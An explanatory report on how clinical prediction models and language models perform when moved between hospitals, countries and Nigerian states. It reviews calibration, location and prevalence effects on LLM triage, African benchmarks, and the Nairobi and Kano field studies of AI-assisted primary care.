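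Zech and colleagues then isolated the effect of prevalence by choosing training images so that the two hospitals differed only in their pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This gap came from the difference in prevalence between the training hospitals, so knowing the prevalence in Indiana would not have revealed it. Other differences between the hospitals and their departments may also have contributed to the original loss.

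### A pneumonia model in Malawi

In *Prediction of hospitalisation in young children with pneumonia in Malawi*, Staunton, Makrooni and colleagues (2026) worked in a setting much closer to a Nigerian primary health centre. They trained a model on data from 2,053 children with pneumonia at nine primary care centres in northern Malawi and tested it on data from 456 children at two centres. The model was designed to predict hospital admission or death within seven days, but only one child died, so in practice it predicts admission.

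| Measure | Nine training centres | Two test centres |
|---|---|---|
| Children admitted to hospital | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Calibration intercept (ideally 0) | 0.35 | −0.32 |
| Calibration slope (ideally 1) | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| Expected calibration error (ideally 0) | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The training figures come from children whose data the researchers held back when fitting the model. The precision-recall measure, which reflects how many of the model's alarms are correct, fell much further than the AUC. This measure also appeared in the RARE25 competition.

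The table reports discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. If we pair a child who was later admitted to hospital with one who was not, an AUC of 0.87 means that the admitted child had the higher predicted risk in 87% of such pairs. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match actual admission rates. If a model gives 100 children a 50% risk, about 50 of them should be admitted.

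A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every child's predicted risk would make a well-calibrated model underestimate risk without changing the ranking. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe two models for predicting hospital readmission with almost identical AUCs, 0.670 and 0.671. On average, the first model's predictions differed from the observed rates by 0.6 percentage points and the second's by 15.4.

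The intercept and slope show how to correct the Malawi model's predictions. If *p* is the predicted risk and *r* is the estimated true risk at the test centres, then

log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) = −0.32 + 1.13 × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Predicted risk | Estimated true risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% |

Most of the predictions were too high. A clinic wanting to refer every child with a true risk of at least 25% would need to set its cut-off at a predicted risk of about 33%. This error is fairly easy to fix, because the correction requires estimating only two numbers from local patients. Lost discrimination is harder to recover, because this kind of correction does not improve how the model ranks children by risk.

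The expected calibration error of 0.16 is hard to reconcile with these corrections. It implies an average gap of 16 percentage points, but the largest gap the formula can produce is less than nine. Groups with very few children may have inflated the error.

### Why the Malawi results changed

The lower admission rate explains little of the change. A fall from 14.3% to 12.1% would by itself move the intercept by about −0.20, the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds of admission, but the intercept moved by −0.67. The test data include only 55 admissions, so the intercept of −0.32 is uncertain by at least 0.3 either way. The lower admission rate could not explain the fall in AUC, because a change in prevalence alone would have left it at 0.95.

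Staunton and colleagues collected their training data between December 2022 and April 2023 and their test data at other centres in 2016, so their study cannot separate the effect of changing centres from the effect of the seven-year gap. The case mix clearly differed: 14.5% of the test children had a positive malaria RDT, compared with 7.8% of the training children.

Recording habits had probably changed too. Nasal flaring was more common in the test data (43%, compared with 17%), but chest indrawing was less common (34%, compared with 49%). Both are signs that a child is struggling to breathe, so both should have been more common if the test children had simply been sicker.

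Care may also have differed. Admission depends on beds, staff and the family's circumstances as well as the child's illness, so similar children might have been admitted one year and sent home another. A model trained on admissions learns the effects of these factors along with the signs of severe disease.

Missing data make the calibration results especially uncertain. Only 104 of the test children had complete records, and Staunton and colleagues filled in the missing values for the others from similar children. When they trained and tested the model on complete records alone, the AUC was almost the same, at 0.86, but the intercept was +0.75, meaning the predictions were too low instead of too high. Anyone adjusting a model for a new clinic should therefore decide how to handle missing entries before estimating the correction.

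Four older risk scores and WHO's own severity criteria did much worse than the new model, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.66 at the test centres. The four scores were at a disadvantage because they were designed to predict deaths among hospital patients. Hooli, Colbourn and colleagues (2016) developed one of them, RISC-Malawi, in Malawi itself (*Predicting Hospitalised Paediatric Pneumonia Mortality Risk*), but its AUC was only 0.61. Being developed in the right country did not make up for the differences in the patients and the outcome predicted.

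All five older methods had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.59 at the training centres and higher AUCs at the test centres, so the test children were not harder to rank in general. The new model more likely scored lower because it lost an advantage it had at the centres that supplied its training data.

The model's most important input was the child's temperature. If children with malaria in a high-transmission area often have lower temperatures, as they did in Ghana, a model like this could do worse there than it did in Malawi.

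### Transfers that succeeded

Some models perform almost as well when they are moved to a new setting. In Auto-MD-bench, AI agents build prediction models from medical data. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores of these models, and of simple models they built themselves, with and without a change of setting. They adjusted the scores so that an uninformative prediction would score zero.

| Prediction and change of setting | Share of the original score kept |
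|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, new American hospitals | 99–100% |
| Death from breast cancer, later years | 97–103% |
| Return of breast cancer or death, from a registry to a trial | 85–100% |
| Onset of sepsis, new hospital | 41–63% |
| Onset of sepsis, new hospital, with 500 of its patients added to the training data | 34–67% |

One possible reason for the contrast between the two hospital tasks is that the intensive care models were trained on data from many hospitals, while the sepsis models in the fourth row were trained on data from one. A triage model built from Nigerian records might therefore work better if it were trained on 100 patients from each of 20 clinics in several states rather than 2,000 from one clinic.

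The tasks also differed in their outcomes and scoring. Death is the same event in every hospital, but the recorded start of sepsis can depend on when staff order tests and begin treatment. The sepsis score also penalises late and false alarms, so an alarm threshold that suits one hospital can lose points at another even if the model ranks patients equally well. The local patients helped only partly, raising the best agent's share from 52% to 67%.

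The sepsis loss is also less certain than it appears in the table. Zhou and colleagues used the same test patients in both comparisons for intensive care, but for sepsis the original score came from patients at both hospitals and the new score came only from patients at the second. If the second hospital's patients were harder to assess, part of the apparent loss was not caused by the move.

AI systems that look for malaria parasites in images of blood also seem to work in many countries. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic* (Faratisha, Yunita and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 6,754 patients from countries including Ghana, Peru and Bangladesh. The systems had an overall sensitivity of 89.2% and specificity of 89.7%. Seven of the studies reported external validation, but the review does not compare each system's results with those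 from the place where its developers trained it.

Automated reading of blood slides is an easier problem than triage, because malaria parasites look much the same in Ghana and Peru, while the symptoms of a child with malaria may differ. Most of the remaining difficulties concern measurement. Poorly stained slides cause false positives, and the systems miss more infections when there are few parasites. Even a correct result could mislead a health worker in Zamfara, as a positive RDT could, because a child can carry parasites while another illness causes the fever.

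### What applies to language models

None of these studies tested a language model as a triage tool, and the sizes of the losses do not apply to language models. The Malawi model learned its risk estimates from nine centres, and the sepsis models learned theirs from one hospital. A language model learns from a vast range of text, so there is no single hospital where its score is likely to be inflated. It might lose less performance when it moves to a new state, but it might also do poorly in both states if its training text contains little about fevers in Nigerian clinics.

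The problems that come from patients and records apply to any tool. A language model cannot use a breathing rate that nobody wrote down, and it may misread "very sick child" if staff at two clinics use the phrase differently. A different mix of illnesses will change its overall error rates, as it did for the Rotterdam model and IMCI. Calibration matters less directly, because the models in IyàwóBench return a triage level instead of a risk. The equivalent problem is a model that refers too many or too few patients in the new state, and correcting that means changing the prompt or the rules around the model.

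Developers can also create a home advantage by accident if they keep rewriting the prompt until a model scores well on the Oyo vignettes. These vignettes include no mild non-malarial fevers, so an instruction to refer anyone with a negative RDT would lower the score little, if at all, and could raise it. In a real clinic in Oyo or Kebbi, the same instruction would send every child with a cold and a negative test to hospital.

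## Testing whether a language model uses location and local prevalence

IyàwóBench vignettes record neither the state nor the month. A model can infer the country, because the prompt that Gabriel and colleagues used names Nigeria's guidelines. But unless the free-text notes mention a place, the model will give the same answer for otherwise identical patients in Oyo and Zamfara, apart from random variation. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model would use the patient's location, or whether using it would make the answer better or worse.

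Researchers can test whether a language model uses location and local prevalence by adding that information and keeping everything else fixed. They have done this with countries and cities, but none of the experiments below compared states within one country.

### Adding and swapping locations

An early test dataset is TRINDs, Google's collection of fictional patients with tropical and infectious diseases. Its developers looked up where each disease is common and placed the patient there, according to *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024). For *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (2024), Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues wrote 468 versions of 52 of these cases, with different combinations of symptoms, location, risk factors, age and gender. They ran each version five times, mainly on Gemini Ultra, a leading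 model of the time, and checked the diagnosis.

| Information in the prompt | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| All symptoms | 46.8% |
| All symptoms, age and gender | 44.9% |
| General symptoms only, plus location, risk factors, age and gender | 44.5% |
| Everything | 61.5% |

The 15-point gain from adding everything combines location with risk factors, such as owning domestic animals, so it does not measure the effect of location alone. Location and risk factors also did not make up for missing disease-specific symptoms.

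Asiedu and colleagues then changed every patient's location to San Francisco. Accuracy generally fell, but it fell least when the prompt also included all the symptoms and risk factors. *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025), a later update using Gemini 1.5, adds that the change affected accuracy less for some diseases, such as rabies, than for others.

Some of the accuracy lost after this swap may reflect sound reasoning. For one patient, the expected answer was still sleeping sickness after the move to San Francisco, where a doctor would also think it much less likely. In the original cases, every patient lives where their disease is common, so relying on location helps a model answer correctly. These cases cannot show whether a model that relies on location would miss a disease where it is uncommon.

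More recent experiments show that location can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to disease. In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) used the records of 156 people in Bangladesh, 65 of whom had chronic kidney disease, and changed only the country in the prompt. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, detected all 65 cases when the country was Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, but 51 for Afghanistan and 50 each for Norway and Iceland. Detection also fell for Tonga and Mauritius, where kidney disease is relatively common. Mistral 7B's answers hardly changed, except that it wrongly diagnosed 20 of the 91 healthy people when the country was the United Arab Emirates.

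Munira and Kabir included only people whom both models had classified correctly when the stated country was Bangladesh, so changing the country could only lower the score. The experiment shows that the answers were unstable, but not that the models work best for Bangladesh.

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested how Gemini 3.5 Flash triaged a 38-year-old patient with two weeks of headache with blurred vision and morning nausea. The model assessed each version of the case 30 times.

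| Language and stated location | Runs advising the emergency room |
|---|---|
| English, none | 30% |
| English, United States | 40% |
| English, Tokyo | 7% |
| English, Mumbai | 0% |
| Hindi, none | 0% |
| Hindi, United States | 73% |

The model's advice changed even though its assessment of the illness did not. Without a stated location, its average severity rating was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in all six languages tested. The model's written reasoning never mentioned location, so a reviewer could not have found the effect by reading it.

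Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and follows that country's medical customs. This can only be part of the explanation, because the emergency-room rate still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every prompt placed the patient in the United States. All 450 runs concern one patient, so the size of the effect may be very different for a child with a fever. Still, naming a Nigerian state could similarly change a model's advice through assumptions about the state's hospitals rather than its malaria.

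In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), adding plausible but irrelevant details changed Gemini's diagnosis in 40% of the altered cases and ChatGPT's in 30%. So if a model's answer changes when "Zamfara" is added, that is weak evidence that the model uses any facts about Zamfara.

### Whether models know how common illnesses are

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with ten large American datasets, one of which covers conditions such as diabetes and asthma by state. Estimates scored 100 if they were statistically indistinguishable from the real figures and 0 if they were no better than an uninformed guess. The best open models averaged 41 on questions about one characteristic, such as age or state, and 33 on questions that combined several.

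GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of the harder questions, but neither clearly beat the score of 46 achieved by a simple rule that gave the national average for everyone. Web search did not help on the 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored zero. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are probably out of date. But the test covered one of the best-documented populations in the world, and a model's training data probably contains far less about fevers in Kebbi.

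A language model can simulate convincing individual patients without reproducing accurate frequencies across a population. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) examined 28,800 simulated mental health responses from four models. The models rarely produced a clinically impossible patient, but the responses as a whole did not match any real population.

### Whether models use a probability correctly

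A model could give the correct prevalence of malaria and still misestimate how much a test result changes the chance of disease. An older study, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, compared estimates from a language model and 553 clinicians of the chance of disease before and after a test. These are the median estimates for pneumonia.

| | Reference range | Model | Clinicians |
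|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| After a negative result | 10–19% | 25% | 50% |

The reference figures imply that a positive result multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6 and a negative result divides them by about 3. The model's median estimates imply that a positive result multiplies the odds by about 7 and a negative result divides them by about 8. Its estimate after a negative result was fairly close only because it started with too high a probability and then lowered it too much. Adjusting too much after a malaria RDT would do most harm in a state like Zamfara, where a positive result is weak evidence.

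Health workers also find it hard to combine prevalence with test accuracy. Across 13 studies in the review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, between 0% and 61% of participants did so correctly.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how strongly a number in the prompt affects a model's estimate. They gave a model the records of intensive care patients, along with an earlier estimate of the risk that the patient would soon need a ventilator. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, with the records unchanged, raised the model's own estimate by 26 percentage points. The average error was 59 points when the earlier estimate pointed away from the actual outcome and 33 points when it pointed towards it. Changing the instructions in the prompt did not make the model update its estimates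 reliably.

Whether a 26-point change in the estimate is too large or too small depends on what the number given to the model represents. Here it was an invented earlier opinion, which should have had little effect on the estimate, whereas a true local prevalence should have far more. If a patient's findings are equally common with and without an illness, raising its prevalence from 10% to 90% should raise the estimate by 80 points.

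### African benchmarks built from local questions

Several African benchmarks use questions that are much closer than those in TRINDs to the ones that come up in a Nigerian clinic. In Kenya, *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compared five models with local clinicians on 507 vignettes, drawn at random from 5,107. Physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. For agreement with guidelines, clinicians averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. Physicians also rated the models higher for safety.

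In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. Experts rated 524 question-and-answer pairs, and the best model, Gemini-2, scored on average 0.83 points higher than local general practitioners. Models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language.

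*Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) presents a second Kenyan benchmark, based on the country's national guidelines. A model used the guidelines to generate thousands of questions in English and Swahili, which Kenyan physicians then revised. Questions made this way have one correct answer for the whole country, except where the guidelines distinguish between regions.

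None of the three abstracts reports results by county, district or malaria level. The Kenyan vignette study reports them by model and type of rating, the Rwandan study by model and language, and the guideline study mentions only large performance gaps on local scenarios. The Rwandan researchers know which districts took part, so they could perhaps add results by district, but 524 pairs would leave only about 130 per district.

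Such a breakdown would also be hard to interpret, because health workers in one district may ask harder questions. The same applies to AfriMed-QA, which *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a set of more than 15,000 exam questions from 16 African countries. Using the same patient in every location avoids this problem.

### A paired test

An official can run such a test with the IyàwóBench vignettes and a few extra cases of mild non-malarial fever. Each patient appears in several versions that differ in one detail:

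- **State:** Oyo or Zamfara.
- **Month:** March or September.
- **RDT result:** positive, negative or not done.
- **Supplied figure:** for example, "malaria causes 30% of fevers at this clinic" or "60%".
- **Controls:** an exact repeat of the original, and a version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

The state's name and the supplied prevalence figure test different abilities. If the figure changes a model's estimate of malaria but the state's name does not, the model can use prevalence but may not have learned the state's prevalence, and the clinics should put the figure in the prompt. If the irrelevant sentence changes as many answers as the state's name does, there is no good evidence that the model uses location.

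Clinicians need to write down the expected answers before anyone runs the model, because almost any change can look reasonable afterwards. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025) describes the balance they have to strike. Care should reflect how common illnesses are locally, but giving similar patients different scores solely because of their region is an error. For a triage tool, that might mean:

| Patient | What changes | Expected result |
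|---|---|---|
| Child in a coma | Any detail | REFER NOW every time |
| Child with fever, stiff neck and positive RDT | Malaria figure rises | REFER NOW every time, with meningitis still a possible diagnosis |
| Child with fever and headache, no danger signs | Prompt reports a meningitis outbreak | TREAT HERE becomes REFER TODAY |
| Child with mild fever, no RDT | Malaria figure rises | Malaria becomes more likely, but the child stays at the clinic |
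| Child with a cold and negative RDT | State | TREAT HERE every time |

A model's judgement can change even when its triage label doesn't. In one example from *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), removing a family history of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis greatly lowered one model's confidence in that diagnosis but left it at the top of the list. The same removal changed another model's top diagnosis. The IyàwóBench prompt already includes a request for a diagnosis after the triage level, and the official could also ask for the chances of malaria and meningitis.

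Asking a model for these chances directly is better than reading them from the probabilities it assigns to its next word. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* states in its full title that next-word probabilities are not the same as the probability of a disease before testing.

With 40 patients, eight versions of each and five runs per version, the test needs 1,600 answers. In the Kenyan vignette study, an answer cost between 0.8 and 1.7 US cents, which would put the total below $30. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but five runs on one child still count as one patient, so the official should take the most common answer for each version and count the patients whose answer changed. If 10 of the 40 moved up in urgency and 2 moved down, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. For a child in a coma, a downgrade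 in any run is a failure, even if the most common answer stays the same.

### One case worked by odds

Suppose a six-year-old has fever, a headache, no danger signs and a positive RDT. As in the earlier outbreak example, the chance of meningitis before the test is 0.1% in an ordinary week and 2% in an outbreak, and referral is right when the chance is above 0.5%. Suppose also that malaria causes 30% of fevers not due to meningitis in Oyo and 60% in Zamfara. As in the earlier RDT estimates, the test detects every malarial fever. In fevers with other causes, including meningitis, it is positive by coincidence 23% of the time in Oyo and 64% in Zamfara.

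Among feverish children without meningitis in Zamfara, the share who test positive is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.64, or about 86%. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of meningitis by 0.64 / 0.86, or 0.75. In an outbreak, the odds fall from 2/98, or 0.0204, to 0.0153, a chance of 1.5%. By the same steps, a negative result multiplies the odds by 2.5.

| Version | Before the test | After a positive RDT | After a negative RDT | Right decision |
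|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyo, ordinary week | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.14% | TREAT HERE |
| Zamfara, ordinary week | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.25% | TREAT HERE |
| Zamfara, outbreak | 2% | 1.5% | 4.9% | REFER TODAY |

For this child, news of an outbreak should change the triage level, but the RDT result should not. In Zamfara, the RDT would affect the decision only if the chance of meningitis before the test were between about 0.2% and 0.7%. A positive result also lowers the odds of meningitis less there than in Oyo, where it halves them.

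### The risk of explaining away meningitis

Strong evidence for malaria should make meningitis somewhat less likely, because either could explain the fever. But a model may dangerously underestimate the chance of meningitis when its prompt says that malaria is common.

In the worked case, set during the outbreak in Zamfara, raising malaria's share of the other fevers from 30% to 60% only lowers the chance of meningitis after a positive RDT from 1.7% to 1.5%. If the additional malaria patients come on top of the clinic's existing patients, they also dilute the share with meningitis, and the chance falls to about 0.9%. Referral is still the right decision, so a model that switches to TREAT HERE has adjusted too much for the extra malaria.

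None of these studies tested malaria against meningitis, but a radiology experiment shows a similar effect. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 published quiz cases and counted how often its top three diagnoses included the correct one. They did in 64.9% of cases with no context, 70.2% when the prompt said that rare diseases were likely, and 59.9% when it described a primary care clinic. In some of the cases the model missed only after the clinic description was added, it had replaced a rare disease with more common ones. The clinic description was false for these cases, so the drop does not mean that accurate information about a real clinic would do harm overall. It does show that such information could make diagnosis worse for patients with rare illnesses while improving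 it for everyone else.

Other evidence suggests that models may err towards caution. In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, strong signs of deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. No model in the first IyàwóBench paper rated an emergency TREAT HERE, although none of its prompts included malaria prevalence.

The benchmark's 30 meningitis vignettes can test whether malaria information wrongly changes a model's answer. Each vignette would appear in four versions, combining a positive or negative malaria rapid diagnostic test with low or high local malaria prevalence, and the correct answer should remain REFER NOW in all four. Even if no answer changed, the true rate of dangerous changes could still be as high as about 10%, so testing a tool meant for the northern meningitis belt would require more than 30 such cases.

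If the answers change, the official could add the current meningitis situation to the prompt alongside the malaria figure and repeat the test. The official could also move the calculation out of the language model. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a system in which a separate program combines the patient's symptoms using Bayes' rule. The system's accuracy was nearly the same for common and rare diseases, whereas a language model alone did much worse on the rare ones.

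## Judging what the Nairobi and Kano field studies cover

Unlike written cases, field studies can show what happens when a health worker ignores a model's advice or a patient leaves out a symptom. Researchers have run several field studies of language models in African clinics. The two most useful to a Nigerian official took place in Nairobi and in Kano, which is in the same north-western zone as Kebbi and Zamfara.

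A field study provides evidence only about the kinds of patients it enrolled. Before looking at the main result, the official should count the patients who resemble those expected in the new state. A study of 10,000 patients, few of whom have malaria, provides less evidence about malaria triage than a study of 300 feverish children in Zamfara in September.

### The Nairobi trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Those in the study worked at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, all run by Penda Health, a private network. During each visit, the software sent the officer's notes to the model and displayed a green, yellow or red signal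 with advice, which the officer could disregard.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned transfer to higher-level care, and a missed diagnosis or referral. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI advice and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI advice (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not show that the advice helped, but it makes a large harm unlikely.

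Without the adjustment, the odds ratio would be about 1.08, in the opposite direction from the adjusted ratio. Officers with AI advice saw 73% of the patients at the Zimmerman clinic but only 13% of those at Pipeline. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman for other reasons, the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was. Differences in case mix can distort comparisons within one city as well as between states.

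Officers also did not always act on good advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of these cases and not at all in 23%. A benchmark score measures the model's answers, so it can overstate the model's effect on patients.

### Few malaria patients and no immediate emergencies

Only 59 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis received a malaria drug. Thirteen of them had a negative malaria test or no test, 7 treated without AI advice and 6 with it. The confidence interval for the effect on incorrect prescribing runs from 0.17 to 3.43, so the advice could have cut such errors by 83% or more than tripled them. The other 46 patients had a positive test. A clinic in Zamfara that saw 50 feverish patients a day, 60% of them with a positive RDT, would see 46 positive patients within two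 days.

The trial also provides little evidence about emergencies, because Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. Serious events were rare among the remaining patients, with 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths. Detecting a modest effect on these events would have required more than 100,000 patients, according to calculations made during the trial. A model that often under-triaged meningitis could have produced the same overall result.

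The trial is much more informative about the mild non-malarial fevers that IyàwóBench lacks. About 60% of the patients had a febrile or infectious illness, and hardly any of them received malaria treatment. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes and AI advice from 2,000 visits within a year of publication. Nigerian clinicians could base new TREAT HERE vignettes on some of those notes, after checking that similar illnesses occur in their own clinics.

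The effect of the advice appeared to vary little between the 16 clinics, but this is weak evidence that it would be similar elsewhere. The estimated variation puts the odds ratio at most clinics between about 0.5 and 1.2, but with only about 12 treatment failures per clinic, the data are also compatible with a range from 0.2 to 2.8. The clinics also shared an employer, a record system and a programme of regular audits. A rural public clinic in Zamfara would differ from them in more ways than they differed from one another.

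### Kano in the dry season

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the care plans that 21 community health workers wrote at two private clinics in the city of Kano with the versions they revised after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated each patient independently, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans never affected treatment, so bad advice could not harm anyone, but the workers might have chosen differently if they had been responsible for the patient.

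The study covered 660 visits between January 30 and May 26, 2025. The table shows who would have received a malaria test among the 575 patients whose malaria status the researchers could establish. They counted patients without a recent fever as negative unless a physician's test showed otherwise.

| | Health worker before AI feedback | Health worker after AI feedback | On-site physician |
|---|---|---|---|
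| Malaria-positive patients tested | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria-positive patients missed | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Malaria-negative patients tested | 300 | 278 | 129 |

The feedback reduced negative tests by 22, or 3.8 percentage points, and left the number of missed cases about the same, with one extra. In that case, the health worker misunderstood the model's advice to confirm a positive malaria test before treatment, and deleted the test from the plan but kept the drug.

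The AI reduced malaria testing without clearly making it better targeted. Of the 23 tests removed overall, one would have been positive, about the same rate as among all the tests the workers had first planned (13 of 313). The reduction may be due to the prompt, which included an instruction to recommend a malaria test only if nothing else explained the fever. The result therefore does not show that the model accounted for malaria being rare in Kano at that time of year.

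Following that instruction could do much more harm in another season. A clinic that skips 100 malaria tests misses about four infections when 4% would be positive and about 60 when 60% would be, although some of those 60 patients would have a fever caused by another illness.

Of the 575 patients, 15 (2.6%) had malaria, or 3.9% of the 382 with a test result. In the 2025 household survey, 36.8% of young children in Kano state tested positive by RDT, more than nine times the share among the tested patients. The survey rate in Zamfara was less than three times the rate in Oyo, so malaria rates can differ more between two groups in one state than between children of the same age in two states.

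Season and age probably explain much of the gap. The survey tested children under five during and just after the rains. The study's patients all came in the dry season, and only 6% were under five. They also attended private clinics in a large city, while the survey included villages. These effects cannot be separated by comparing the two figures. An official in Kano should therefore not assume that a tool tested in the state has been tested on the kind of patients who fill its clinics in September.

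### Why reviewers disagreed about the same patients

Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic physicians in Kano to judge the plans for 59 patients from the written records. This sample included only patients whose original plan the on-site physician had rated as very harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings. It therefore does not represent the whole study, but it allows a direct comparison of the on-site and academic physicians' judgments. The table shows the effect of AI feedback in percentage points.

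| Effect of AI feedback on | Academic reviewers, 59 patients | On-site physicians, same 59 | On-site physicians, 450 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 | −1.8 |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 | −0.9 |
| Plans rated less harmful than the alternative | +25.4 | −7.1 | +2.8 |

The academic reviewers found a clear improvement on all four measures. For the same 59 patients, the on-site physicians found slightly fewer errors and harms in the revised plans, but when they rated one plan as less harmful than the other, it was more often the original. None of the differences they found was statistically significant. The two groups agreed on whether a plan could cause short-term harm hardly more often than they would have by chance.

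High blood pressure seems to explain much of the disagreement. The model often led health workers to do more about it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk. But the on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

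The prompt included a rule to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, but the paper's example of feedback begins with an instruction for the health worker to recheck a patient's blood pressure immediately. A model may not follow a local rule even when the prompt includes it.

Neither group of reviewers is a perfect standard. The on-site physicians compared each plan with their own, so they could have marked down a good idea they had missed, and they would have left 6 of the 15 malaria patients untested. Replacing the reviewers with a language model would not solve the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge the original plans, it found potential short-term harm in about 96% of them, compared with roughly half for the on-site physicians.

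The Nairobi clinics show a similar gap between records and patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of them before the trial. Several of the researchers worked for Penda Health or OpenAI. Physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had AI advice. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

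The published figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 55% of visits without AI advice, yet fewer than 5% of those patients later reported feeling unwell. Many of the errors were probably too minor to affect recovery, or the patients would have recovered anyway. The AI may also improve the notes more than the care. In the later trial, reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI advice, but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

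Agreement with guidelines does not show that advice is safe, either. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from the same network, dating from July to September 2024. The model's advice matched local guidelines in 1,455 records, but the reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115, so at least 101 records had advice that both matched the guidelines and was harmful. Clinicians carried 67 of the harmful recommendations into their final notes. In 118 other cases, the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version.

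Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team had earlier scored 99 pieces of advice from the first version of the tool and found none unsafe. If the true rate of harmful advice had been 7.8%, as in the larger review, a sample of 99 would contain no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 tries. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but it is at least as likely that the reviewers used different standards.

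These disagreements also affect how much weight a benchmark deserves. One person labelled the cases in IyàwóBench by applying guidelines to written descriptions, so the labels cannot reflect anything that only an examination would reveal. An official reading a field study should check who judged the AI's advice, whether those reviewers had seen the patient, and whether they worked for the organisation that built the tool.

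### Looking for evidence from high-transmission areas

Uganda has far more malaria than Nairobi, so a recent pilot there could be more relevant to Zamfara. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* that the judgements of an AI-assisted system for monitoring fevers in four districts agreed closely with those of village health workers.

High agreement between the AI and health workers does not show that either is accurate. Suppose that 60 of 100 feverish children have malaria, and both the health worker and the AI say that all 100 do. They agree every time, but both are wrong about 40 children. Before relying on the pilot, an official would need the organisers' full report, including the months when it ran, the children's test results and what happened to the children that both the AI and the health workers considered safe.

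It is also unclear whether the system uses a language model. The non-profit Medic (2025) announced a project to monitor fevers in Kenya and Uganda with HealthPulse AI, which reads photographs of malaria RDTs. This may be the project behind the pilot, but the announcement names no districts. *Evaluating the performance of an artificial intelligence-based electronic reader* (2025) assessed the HealthPulse app on malaria tests in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda. The app agreed well with trained readers, but did worse when the test line was faint. Even a perfectly accurate app would only report whether the test was positive, not whether the child needed to go to hospital.

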